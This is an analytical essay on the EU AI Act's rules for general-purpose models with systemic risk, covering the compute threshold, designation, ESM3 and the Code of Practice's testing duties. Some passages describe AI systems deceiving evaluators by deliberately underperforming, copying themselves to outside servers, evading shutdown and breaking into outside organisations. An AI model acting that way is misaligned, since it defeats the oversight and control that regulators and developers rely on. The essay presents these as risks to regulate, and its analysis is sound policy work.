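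The three governments' argument was essentially the original case for intended purpose. It works for recruitment, where a business decides to use a model on job applicants and an inspector can visit that business. It fails when someone uses a model to develop a pathogen, because that person is a criminal who won't carry out a risk assessment. The developer may then be the only law-abiding party able to prevent the harm. If a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no application to regulate.

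The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Kutterer, who worked from a leaked draft from the day before, describes it as a mixture of Parliament's substance and the Council's structure, with parts borrowed from two recent EU laws. The negotiators took the idea of basic duties for everyone and heavier ones for the largest from the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. They also copied a procedure from the Digital Markets Act that lets a company argue that it does not belong in the heavier category.

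The Act placed the heavier duties, on systemic risk, on developers of models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A recital gave examples of systemic risks that were not among the risks in Parliament's duties, including easier weapons development, stronger cyberattacks, problems of human control and models that copy themselves. Kutterer suggests that time pressure and the public debate about existential risk both contributed to this result.

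France, Germany and Italy got part of what they wanted. The risk duties do not apply to most developers, and the Act kept codes, but as a way to show compliance with binding law rather than as a substitute for it. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May.

The meaning of "safety" also changed as the bill developed. *AI Safety* (2024) points out that in the 2021 draft the word mostly referred to people's safety or to the safety components of products. By December 2023, it argues, lawmakers were more concerned with the safety of the AI, and the safety of people had arguably "taken a backseat". This contrast is overstated for the model duties, because the harms people fear most from these models are still death and injury.

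### Whether models still sit badly in a product law

If critics object that general-purpose models don't fit a product template, defenders of Chapter V can point out that lawmakers noticed the misfit and wrote different rules for models. The definition of a general-purpose model does not mention an intended purpose, and the duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever the provider says its model is for. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) likewise describes the model rules as later additions that depart from the Act's product-safety framework.

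Kutterer denies that this departed from the Act's risk-based approach, which imposes heavier duties for greater risks. She argues that systemic risks, by their nature, are not confined to one use, so the legislators simply added a category of risk. She is right that a law can be risk-based without relying on intended purpose. Intended purpose was only a way of estimating how dangerous a system might be, and legislators can use capabilities for that instead.

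Boine and Rolnick wrote before the December deal, so their criticism concerns the Commission's draft and Parliament's amendments. They identify three mistaken assumptions in the draft: that AI is dangerous only in sensitive settings, that it harms only individuals, and that the harm comes from faulty data. Their counterexamples include a companion chatbot that was not deployed in a sensitive setting but encouraged a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021. They also mention malware and weapons of mass destruction, which could harm a large part of the population even if the model's data were flawless.

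Chapter V largely addresses this part of their case, at least for the most capable models. But it would not have covered the drug-discovery model, because a model that only designs molecules is probably not general enough to count as general-purpose. Such a model can fall outside both halves of the Act, since its purpose is harmless and its abilities are narrow.

Boine and Rolnick thought Parliament's version was much better than the draft, but doubted that anyone could comply with all of it. They argued that no developer can make a general-purpose model behave predictably, because nobody can try every input in every context and developers keep retraining their models. They added that performance and safety both depend on the context of use. The final Act dropped Parliament's predictability requirement, the one most obviously impossible to meet.

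Their point about context is also weaker for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones. The hospital, the country and the applicants all affect whether a model is accurate enough to rank nurses' job applications. Context has much less effect on whether it can give workable instructions for making a pathogen, although the user's skill and equipment matter. A developer can therefore test for a few very dangerous abilities without knowing what its customers will do with the model, though it can't prove that an ability is absent.

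The reply does not address another of their objections, which concerns self-assessment. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning of catastrophic risks while Meta disputed them, so different companies could assess very similar models differently. Boine and Rolnick feared that this would favour the riskier models, because a company that found serious risks would have to delay its release while one that found none could go ahead. Chapter V leaves the assessment to the provider and requires no outside certificate, so providers still have an incentive to find no serious risks, although the Commission can now check their work.

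Chapter V didn't fix the rest of the Act either. The recruitment firm still has to satisfy the high-risk rules for a model someone else designed. Under the final text, the model's developer must give the firm documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations, which helps but doesn't change the training data. A school or local council that turns a general chatbot into an exam marker may become the provider of that system, and Boine and Rolnick doubted that such bodies had the resources to meet a provider's duties.

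### Pacing, the regulatory lens and path dependence

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, focus instead on the risk that the Act will fail if nobody allows for the structural differences between the two traditions it combines, product-safety law and the protection of fundamental rights. They explain the difficulties using three themes from writing on law and technology: the pacing problem, the regulatory lens and institutional path dependence.

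The pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than law, only partly explains the history of the Act's model duties. ChatGPT appeared while the Council was completing its position, but GPT-3 was already available when the Commission published its draft, and critics had raised the problem of general-purpose AI with the Council by November 2021. Slow lawmaking also helped in one respect, because if Parliament had finished its text before ChatGPT came out, the Act might well have passed without Chapter V.

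To address pacing, *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends comprehensive and rapid "regulatory learning", in which authorities revise their practice as they gain experience. Chapter V allows some of this, because it leaves the methods of assessment open and lets the Commission change the computation threshold without a new law.

A regulatory lens is the set of categories lawmakers use to understand a technology, which affects the problems they notice. Almada and Petit's earlier working paper, also titled *The EU AI Act* (2022), used the phrase "a mismatch between means and ends" instead. Lawmakers who look at AI as a product will notice manufacturers, users and defects, but they may overlook, for example, how a welfare office reaches its decisions. Kaminski and Selbst similarly examine what follows when a law treats AI systems as products rather than as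 bureaucratic processes. This criticism is mostly about how the Act protects rights. It also applied to models in 2021, when lawmakers focused on what a system was for and overlooked the dangers of what it could do, but Chapter V corrected that oversight.

Institutional path dependence, in which earlier choices and the existing bodies that carry them out constrain later choices, is the theme that matters most for the model duties. Boine and Rolnick use it to explain why the Commission kept the approach of its White Paper although models without a purpose were already on sale. By 2023 the legislators were amending a long draft about systems, and starting again would have taken years, so they added a chapter and kept much of the surrounding vocabulary. The duties still belong to a "provider" and depend on "placing on the market", terms from law about manufacturers who finish a product and then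 sell it. Legislators knew that a model has no intended purpose, but they did not rethink every other product concept for models.

The conflict between product safety and fundamental rights matters less here. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that rights law uses proportionality assessments to give each individual the greatest possible protection. That is hard to reconcile with product-safety law's acceptance of tolerable risks. A duty to prevent mass casualties doesn't raise this difficulty because it protects life and health, as toy law does. The conflict remains where a systemic risk is a risk to fundamental rights, such as discrimination on a very large scale.

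### Technological neutrality

A more recent objection is to how lawmakers departed from the product-safety template. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that the model rules abandon technological neutrality, a principle the EU has long followed. The paper was written for the think tank CERRE and had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. It describes three versions of the principle: the law should treat technologies with the same function alike, be general enough to survive technical change, and not steer innovation down a particular path.

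They illustrate the danger with telephone calls. In 2002 the EU defined "electronic communications services" by the conveyance of signals, which sounded neutral. Internet calling services such as Skype later turned out to fall outside the definition, although customers used them like ordinary telephones. Traditional operators, which had duties that these competitors lacked, complained until the EU changed the definition.

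CERRE considers the Act's definition of an AI system properly neutral, because it describes what a system does, and the definition of a general-purpose model mostly neutral. In its view, the thresholds based on training computation depart from that neutrality by replacing a judgement about a model's abilities with a single technical measure. Meyers and colleagues expect companies and officials to spend their effort calculating or gaming the number instead of examining the risk.

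They also say that legislators could conceivably have kept the original scheme, because any risk becomes real only when someone uses a system for something. System providers could have remained responsible, with different duties for different uses of the same model. The CERRE paper gives lawmakers' reasons for rejecting this. System providers said they could not be responsible for risks inside somebody else's model, and model developers said the same about what their customers built. Lawmakers also believed that some risks came from the models themselves, whatever their purpose, and did not want one model to face several conflicting sets of rules. The pathogen example supports the lawmakers, since there may be no company after the developer in the chain that has duties under the Act.

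The reply that legislators departed from the product template on purpose therefore justifies having model duties, but not a computation threshold. A better defence is that neutrality has limits, as Meyers and colleagues accept. A technical measure can be reasonable if it tracks risk well enough, and industry asked for something measurable. The threshold also only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, which remain the legal criterion. The duties that follow are neutral in CERRE's sense, because they require providers to assess and reduce risks without prescribing how to build a model.

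The objection is strongest when two models are equally able to help someone make a pathogen but one took much less computation to train. The developer of the model that took more computation has to notify the Commission and can escape the systemic-risk category only in exceptional cases. The other developer may have no systemic-risk duties until somebody recognises what its model can do.

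## Systemic risk: the definition, the compute threshold and the models it misses

A general-purpose model has no intended purpose, so the legislators needed another way to pick out the dangerous ones. They used systemic risk. Under Chapter V, it determines which models carry the heavier duties and which dangers their providers must look for. Article 55 does not require anyone to assess a danger that falls outside the definition, however severe it is.

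Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies that pass a model from its developer to its users.

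Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks and leaves the list open. Some are familiar from the regulation of online platforms, such as disinformation and discriminatory content. Others are potentially catastrophic, such as easier access to biological and nuclear weapons or models that copy themselves. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess four risks in every case, but the legal definition covers more than those four.

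### Market terms in a definition of catastrophe

In the definition of systemic risk, "Union market", "reach" and "value chain" are commercial terms. "Public security" is also familiar to trade lawyers, because Article 36 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU has long let member states restrict imports to protect public security or human life. Only "the society as a whole", the phrase that most easily covers a permanent loss of control over AI, has no obvious precedent in trade law.

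The word order of the definition is a bigger problem than the origin of its wording. Read literally, the definition covers harm to public security, even mass casualties, only if that harm has a significant impact on the EU market. The European Commission appears to accept this reading, since its *General FAQ* describes models that could significantly affect the market through their reach or through potential harm to health, safety and security.

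The worst cases would clearly affect the EU market, as the definition requires. COVID-19 closed factories and borders between member states, and a cyberattack on several countries' power grids would stop trade at once. Smaller attacks are harder to classify. If someone followed a model's instructions and poisoned fifty people in one town, the harm would be grave, but the effect on the EU market would be close to nil. The best answer is that the definition covers risks rather than single events, and the Act defines a risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If the model would give the same instructions to anyone who asked, a regulator should consider all the attacks it makes possible.

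The requirement that a risk can spread across the value chain fits misuse reasonably well. When a developer sells access to a model that can help with a pathogen, every app that uses the model may pass that ability on. Loss of control fits less well, because a model that copies itself onto outside servers spreads without any company supplying it to another. But recital 110 mentions self-copying models and problems of control, so the legislators evidently meant to include them. A court can use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but not to contradict a clear one.

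### The same phrase in banking and platform law

The term "systemic risk" was used in finance before it appeared in the AI Act. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) compares the two meanings. A 2010 EU regulation defines the financial one as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. For example, when a bank fails, its creditors may be unable to pay their own creditors, and the failure can spread until it disrupts the whole financial system.

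Under the AI Act, a model can pose systemic risk without any technical failure. A model that gives correct instructions for making a pathogen, for example, does its damage in society. Carey writes that the concept has widened from failures inside a system to include risks that arise when models interact with society. In practice, a banking supervisor can also study past crises, such as that of 2008, and examine which banks owe money to which, while an AI regulator has no comparable record of crises or map of connections.

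The Digital Services Act also imposes duties concerning systemic risk, but does not define the term. It lists kinds of harm, such as illegal content and damage to elections, and applies the duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Audience size therefore determines which services have these duties, whereas under the AI Act a model with two hundred customers can have systemic risk if it is capable enough.

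### High-impact capabilities

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the required level should change over time. The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the rules.

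It is strange to measure danger by comparing a model with the most advanced ones, because a model can fall behind without becoming less dangerous. Suppose that the best model in the world can talk a biology student through a hazardous procedure. Two years later, a cheap model can give the student the same help, and more developers can provide it. But much better models now exist, so the cheap model is not among the most advanced and may not have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission infers from the words "specific to" in the definition of systemic risk that a model without high-impact capabilities does not present systemic risks, even though it might be as useful to a terrorist as it would have been two years earlier.

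The relative standard has some merit. People understand the newest abilities least, and society may have had time to prepare for older ones, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, though nothing guarantees that it has. A fixed test, such as whether a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, would better fit the purpose of preventing catastrophe. But it would be much harder to administer than a comparison with the market leaders, and legislators had no agreed test of that kind in 2023.

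### Presumption, rebuttal and designation

Because capabilities are difficult to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Providers reserve computing capacity long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Toy makers have no equivalent duty to notify authorities about a product they are still planning.

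With its notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence, which can include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the European Commission assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The heavier duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

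A provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk classification by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that can help with a pathogen but refuses to do so still poses the risk, and its refusals are one way the provider reduces it. This is surely right, because if effective safeguards removed a model from the category, its provider would no longer have a duty to maintain them.

The other way into the category is designation. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that a model below the threshold has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

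- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- benchmark results, including autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks
- reach, which counts as high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
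- the number of registered end-users.

Carey complains that the Annex doesn't explain how to weigh these criteria, or whether a model must meet all of them. The complaint is fair, although the power is meant to give the Commission discretion over models that a numerical threshold misses. Timing is a bigger weakness. The provider of a model above the threshold has duties as soon as the model qualifies, but the provider of a model that the Commission designates as equivalent has them only once it learns of the decision. By then the model may have been on sale for months. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

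### Working out the computation

For ordinary language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (the pieces of words that the model reads). The European Commission also uses this estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter afterwards.

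Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the published figures for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The same calculation for a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. That model's provider has only the basic duties unless the model turns out to match the most advanced models or the Commission designates it. The developer would have to train it on about 24 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

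Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% with either method, so a provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

Which computation counts toward the total matters more than how the total is rounded. Fine-tuning counts, as does the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. In distillation, where developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, the parent's training does not count either.

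This last exclusion could undermine the threshold. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of private training data for the 70-billion-parameter one. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model's total rises to about 7.1 × 10^24 and stays below the threshold, though it has learned from a model well above it. Distillation doesn't copy everything, and the Commission could still designate the smaller model, but the compute total wouldn't indicate that it might need to.

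Carey points to a similar problem with computation during inference, when a trained model is answering questions. Developers can improve results by letting a model work longer on a question. That computation isn't training, so a model can become more capable in use without its total training compute changing.

The lower boundary of Chapter V also depends on computation. The Act gives no number for when a model counts as general-purpose, so the European Commission adopted an indicator based on using more than 10^23 FLOP in training and being able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above the 10^23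 threshold and another 126 that were possibly above it. Carey puts the number of models above 10^25 in 2025 at around 25.

In exceptional cases, the range of tasks a model can actually perform overrides the indicator. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks.

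### Calls to change the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, without a new law. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In October 2025, the Commission's research arm published six studies on general-purpose models, which covered the compute thresholds among other subjects (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025).

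The Commission had still not changed the threshold by April 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote then that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The threshold still appears to be 10^25 in early December 2026.

The threshold could reasonably be raised or lowered. As developers use more computation for training, 10^25 stops distinguishing the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise it. But Article 51(3) also mentions improvements in algorithms, which let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation, and that is a reason to lower it. The choice depends on what the threshold is for. If it should identify the market leaders, as Article 3(64) implies, France and Germany have a good case for raising it. However, a threshold of 10^26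 would take the 405-billion-parameter model out of the presumption, even though that model would be just as able to help someone develop a weapon.

### People who modify a model

The European Commission considers that a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold if the original model has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23 FLOP.

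For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to training it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The European Commission says that few modifications currently meet this criterion. A company that modified someone else's model this much would have the full systemic-risk duties for the resulting model.

Compute is a poor guide to the most worrying modifications. Suppose someone downloads the model and trains it on 100 million more tokens so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. This takes about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly fifty thousand times less than the ratio requires, but it may remove most of what kept the model from helping a would-be poisoner.

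This person could count as a provider under the Guidelines, because the ratio is only an indicator and the underlying test includes whether the modification significantly changes systemic risk. Under the European Commission's less flexible FAQ, modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed one-third. The Guidelines' wording is preferable, though it would be hard to enforce against an anonymous individual. Recital 110 is more useful here, because it lists the potential to remove a model's guardrails among the factors that affect systemic risk. The original provider should therefore consider modifications that take little compute before it releases a model for download.

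Some changes involve no training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, such as the interface. On that definition, a company that connects a model to a web browser and a set of hacking tools has changed the system but not the model. The one-third rule would not apply, even if the combination could do things that the model alone could not.

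### ESM3, a model trained on proteins

ESM3 is a harder case than the drug-discovery model that proposed chemical weapons. It is a family of models that learned from proteins by filling in missing pieces, much as a language model learns from text. A user can supply part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model proposes the rest, which is useful for designing medicines. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the 7-billion and 98-billion-parameter versions only through a filtered online service.

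In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3 could help someone make a biological weapon and that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that no experiment has tested them. They also cite researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to real-world risk, partly because an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory. The case for regulating ESM3 therefore rests on a plausible but unproven danger, though one purpose of a duty to assess risks is to find out whether such dangers are real.

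Their textual argument begins with the condition that only a general-purpose model can be a general-purpose model with systemic risk. ESM3 must therefore have "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks before the question of weapons arises. The Act does not say whether many different tasks within biology are enough.

The recitals leave it unclear whether ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general, and ESM3 seems to fit that description. But recital 99 gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as typical examples. The Guidelines resolve this against ESM3, because their indicator requires language, images or video, and their examples of models outside the scope include one that only models physical systems.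 Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act and the Guidelines together create a blind spot.

The best evidence on the other side is Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind. The Annex also refers to the state of the art for each kind of input and output, which suggests that the Commission could compare a protein model with other protein models rather than with chatbots. But the reference to biological sequences does not prove that a protein model can be general-purpose, because it would still have a use if it applied only to language models that can also read and write genetic sequences.

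Qureshi and colleagues also give inconsistent numbers. They put the smallest version's training computation at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models. But the usual estimate from their own figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens is only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about one-fifteenth of the indicator. The larger number probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, for which the estimate is 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or more if the developers trained on the data several times.

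Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission revise its Guidelines, for instance by dropping the language requirement or adding a test for generality within one field. Dropping the language requirement alone would bring the largest ESM3 model within the indicator, but not the downloadable model, which they worry about most. A test for generality within one field would work better if it did not depend on computation.

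They also propose that the Commission read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under Annex XIII. The Commission could do this without new legislation, and recital 98 provides a respectable argument for it. The provider could reply that such a broad reading would make a large weather model general-purpose too, contrary to the Commission's own Guidelines. The Court of Justice would make the final decision. Designation would be worth attempting if there were good evidence that ESM3 in particular is dangerous, but it would be a weak basis for regulating biological models in general.

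The most reliable remedy is to amend the Act. Qureshi and colleagues would change Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. Legislators would also have to amend the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities and the duties in Article 55, which all refer to general-purpose models, for example by adding "and specialised models designated by the Commission" to each. And they would need to replace the comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, because a protein model can be dangerous even if it cannot match a chatbot at other tasks.

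Other laws might suit the problem better. Qureshi and colleagues mention the proposed European Biotech Act and the EU's export controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The export controls do not currently list biological models, and they would not stop a buyer inside the EU. No amendment can recover the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

### Whether an open definition is a defect

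Carey mainly argues that the Act makes uncertainty about AI a permanent part of the law. Legislators did not know what the most capable models might do, so they wrote a category without clear boundaries and left others to define it. As a result, companies cannot tell in advance what the law requires of them. Carey borrows a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and calls such provisions empty formulas, which give the impression of action while leaving the decisions open.

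The argument for an open definition is that it lets the law cover new dangers as they appear. The Act's history supports this. The 2021 draft listed sensitive uses in detail, but that list did not help when general-purpose models arrived. A closed list of catastrophic risks written in 2023 would have the same weakness. A company could address every risk on it and still ignore a danger that its own tests had revealed.

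One of Carey's examples in fact supports this reply. EU fishing rules once regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists believed this would protect stocks. Some experts later concluded that catching the large fish left a weaker breeding population. The rule's clarity made it hard to correct when the science changed.

Carey's criticism that the 10^25 threshold offers no certainty about the future also goes too far. The threshold is among the most predictable parts of Chapter V, since a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins. It does not identify which harms to look for, but it was never meant to. Carey also objects that the threshold assumes smaller models are safe. The legislators made no such assumption, since they allowed models below the threshold to be designated as posing systemic risk, although ESM3 shows that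 this power may achieve little for a specialised model.

The argument is much stronger on who will define systemic risk if the Act leaves its content open. The companies that create the risk will do much of the defining, by helping to draft the Code of Practice and by assessing their own models. Carey expects them to favour risks that they can measure with technical tests, and notes that the third draft of the Code listed fundamental rights among the risks for "potential consideration" rather than those that providers always had to assess. This preference makes catastrophic risks comparatively likely to get attention, because developers can at least test whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen. Loss of control is harder to test, so it is more likely to be neglected.

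An open definition also makes it harder for the Commission to impose fines. Before fining a provider for missing a danger, it would have to show that the provider could have known the law required an assessment of that danger. The definition covers effects that are "reasonably foreseeable", so a provider has a defence if nobody could have expected the harm. That defence would be very hard to sustain for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which recital 110 names. For a danger that no one has listed, the Commission would probably need evidence that the provider foresaw it, such as the provider's own test results.

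## What providers of models with systemic risk must do

Article 55 imposes four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. These add to the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training content that Article 53 imposes on every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text with the July 2026 amendments, exempts open-source developers from the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

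The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of a reference site that the non-profit maintains, gives the four extra duties. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use
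3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures
4. ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

According to *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate a model, particularly before it first goes on the market, and can use internal or external testers. Under *Recital 115*, cybersecurity includes protection against accidental leaks, theft of the model and attempts to bypass its safety measures.

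Article 55 is not detailed enough for an engineer to work from. It does not mention pathogens, set a deadline for any report or indicate how much risk may remain after mitigation. Those details are in the Safety and Security Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Chapter sets out ten commitments for the providers that sign. Like the Act, it begins with the aim of improving the internal market. It also lists a model's tendency to seek power as a possible source of systemic risk.

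Suppose a company in Lyon plans to start selling a large language model on 4 October 2027. It expects training to take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold, so it notifies the Commission on 3 May, before the main training run.

### The safety framework

The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, its written plan for managing systemic risk across all its models. It must approve the framework within four weeks of the notification, here by 31 May, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the AI Office would see the plan in early June, about four months before the release.

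The framework must define risk tiers and describe the safeguards that each tier would require. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence the company's decisions to proceed. A company without a framework could adapt METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, based the example mainly on the Chapter and wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary developer.

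During training, the Lyon company must run quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as every additional 10^25 FLOP. These tests can be automated and need not meet the standards for a full evaluation. If a test gives a worrying result, the company must look more closely or begin a full assessment. Whatever the results, it must do a full assessment before release.

The company must review its framework at least every twelve months once the model is on the market. It must do so earlier if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company has not followed it. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model at another company can be such a reason. The 2026 incidents, in which models under test broke into outside organisations, are an obvious candidate.

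### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four "specified" risks for every model, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks come from enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds. They include significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they could have, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
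- Loss of control means risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Chapter mentions deception, self-replication and self-improvement among the possible causes.
- Cyber offence covers risks from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Lower barriers and greater impact count here too.
- Harmful manipulation means risks from enabling the strategic distortion of what people believe or do. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the means are persuasion, deception and messages tailored to the individual.

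The CBRN definition covers more than weapons. It would also include any unintended accidents that resulted from a model giving laboratory workers confident but wrong advice about handling a dangerous virus.

Stealing a model is a security failure but not in itself a loss of control, because the thieves can shut down their copy even though the developer cannot. A model that copied itself to a rented server and kept running without anyone's knowledge would meet the definition of loss of control, even if the copy did nothing harmful.

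Harmful manipulation is defined narrowly. The companion chatbot that encouraged a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II probably falls outside the definition, since it was not used to target a large population or influence a decision-maker. A provider might still have to consider such cases as a different risk, because the list is not limited to the four compulsory risks.

For the remaining risks, the Lyon company must work through the five broad types in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole. The Chapter's examples range from major accidents and privacy to concentration of power and animal welfare. The company then decides which of these risks the model could pose on a systemic scale. For each risk it identifies, it must write scenarios of how the harm might happen. One scenario might describe a biology graduate with a small laboratory who uses the model to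 correct failed experiments.

### Testing, inside and outside the company

The company next has to analyse each risk by gathering information that doesn't depend on the model, such as past incidents and expert opinion, evaluating the model, and estimating the probability and severity of harm. This is the traditional product-safety method. But signatories may give the estimate in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", and a more exact figure for an unprecedented catastrophe would often be a guess.

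The rules on evaluations are the most technical part of the Chapter, and probably the best. A test can miss a dangerous ability if the testers don't bring it out. Signatories must therefore use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means getting the most out of the model, for instance by giving it tools, more time or extra training. Their efforts must at least match those of the people they worry might misuse the model, so a few chat prompts aren't enough if the scenario involves experienced hackers.

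Some companies already did part of this in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared published evaluations with the Chapter's rules on elicitation and noted cyber tests with flexible limits on how much text a model could process, and CBRN tests with results for five attempts at a task instead of one.

Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by recognising a test and deliberately doing badly on it. They should have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, since refusals can hide a model's knowledge. The Chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

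Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model. These evaluators cannot depend on the provider financially or in any other way, and they must know both the risk in question and how to test models. Recital 114 leaves the choice between internal and external testing open, so the Code is stricter than the Act here. It excuses a signatory in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible differences, and no other known difference may materially increase the risk.
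- The provider has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Lyon company can't use the first exception, because its model is more capable than any it could use as a reference. The exception mostly benefits smaller or cheaper models. It is fairly lenient, because a model that was on the market before the Chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the signatory knows it well and has no reason to think it unsafe.

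The second exception could matter more for frontier models, since few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. A provider might find every qualified evaluator busy even if it starts its search on time, though it could not honestly claim the exception if it started late.

Suppose the Lyon company finds an evaluator. Over the summer, biology students attempt a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Those who use the model without its safeguards complete many more steps than those who use a search engine.

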